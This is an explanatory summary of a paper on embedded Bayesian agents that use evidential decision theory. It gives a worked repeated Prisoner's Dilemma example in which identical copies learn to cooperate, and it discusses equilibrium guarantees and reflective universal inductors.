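Most reinforcement learners improve their policies using past data, which can mislead them when the other player is also changing. Some newer methods estimate how an agent's moves will affect another agent's learning. According to Meulemans and colleagues, these methods often assume that the other agent isn't doing the same.

They propose an *embedded* Bayesian agent, whose hypotheses describe a whole universe that includes the agent itself. It predicts its own moves as well as the other player's. If it thinks the two players may be similar, it treats its own move as evidence about what the other will do. It then follows evidential decision theory, choosing the move with the best expected payoff given that evidence.

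They illustrate this with two identical agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The discount factor is zero, so the agents care only about the current round and have no reason to fear retaliation. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each gives this probability α, and gives probability 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from a list of deterministic policies. Both agents follow the same deterministic rule, so their moves always match, and every match is evidence that they are copies.

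Let mₖ be the probability that an independently drawn policy would have defected in all of the first k rounds if its opponent did. After k rounds of mutual defection, the agent's probability that it faces a copy is

α / (α + (1 − α)mₖ).

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating is better when this exceeds one half, which is equivalent to the paper's condition, α > mₖ/(1 + mₖ). The table uses α = 0.25 and illustrative values of mₖ.

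| Rounds of mutual defection | mₖ | Probability of a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 0.25 | D |
| **1** | 0.6 | 0.36 | D |
| **2** | 0.4 | 0.45 | D |
| **3** | 0.3 | 0.53 | C |

The agents defect three times and then cooperate forever. With the running payoffs, a probability above 0.1 would be enough, so they would cooperate from the first round.

If α is too small, the agents never cooperate. Suppose an independently drawn policy has a 0.2 chance of defecting forever against a defector. Then mₖ never falls below 0.2, and with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the agents always defect if α is one sixth or less. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α because a universe with two identical agents takes only about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This is a good argument for exact copies, but it doesn't show what happens between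 learners that are merely similar.

Their general theorem guarantees that embedded agents in a repeated game come arbitrarily close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium* if their priors contain a grain of truth and never rule out any of the agents' own moves. In this equilibrium, each agent plays its best reply to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. The theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation, because the cooperating pair and the defecting pair both fit this description, and the prior determines which outcome the agents reach.

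The paper also shows that an ordinary Bayesian agent can learn to cooperate with its copy by believing that its environment copies each of its moves. The agent in effect treats the other learner as Newcomb's predictor. The belief that its moves are copied is false, since neither player's move causes the other's, but two identical deterministic agents can never discover this. If one defects as an experiment, the other also defects in that round. If they used independent random numbers to decide when to experiment, one would sometimes defect while the other cooperated, which would refute the belief.

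To satisfy the grain-of-truth condition more generally, Meulemans and colleagues define a *reflective universal inductor*. Its hypotheses cover all computable universes, and it can also make consistent predictions about universes containing agents that use the same inductor. They prove that such an inductor exists, but it is a mathematical ideal, not a practical algorithm. Since the agents share one inductor, the approach may be open to the same objection as reflective oracles, that the players have to agree on something before they meet. Haggling learners can have different priors and hypotheses, but nobody has yet proved that they cooperate.
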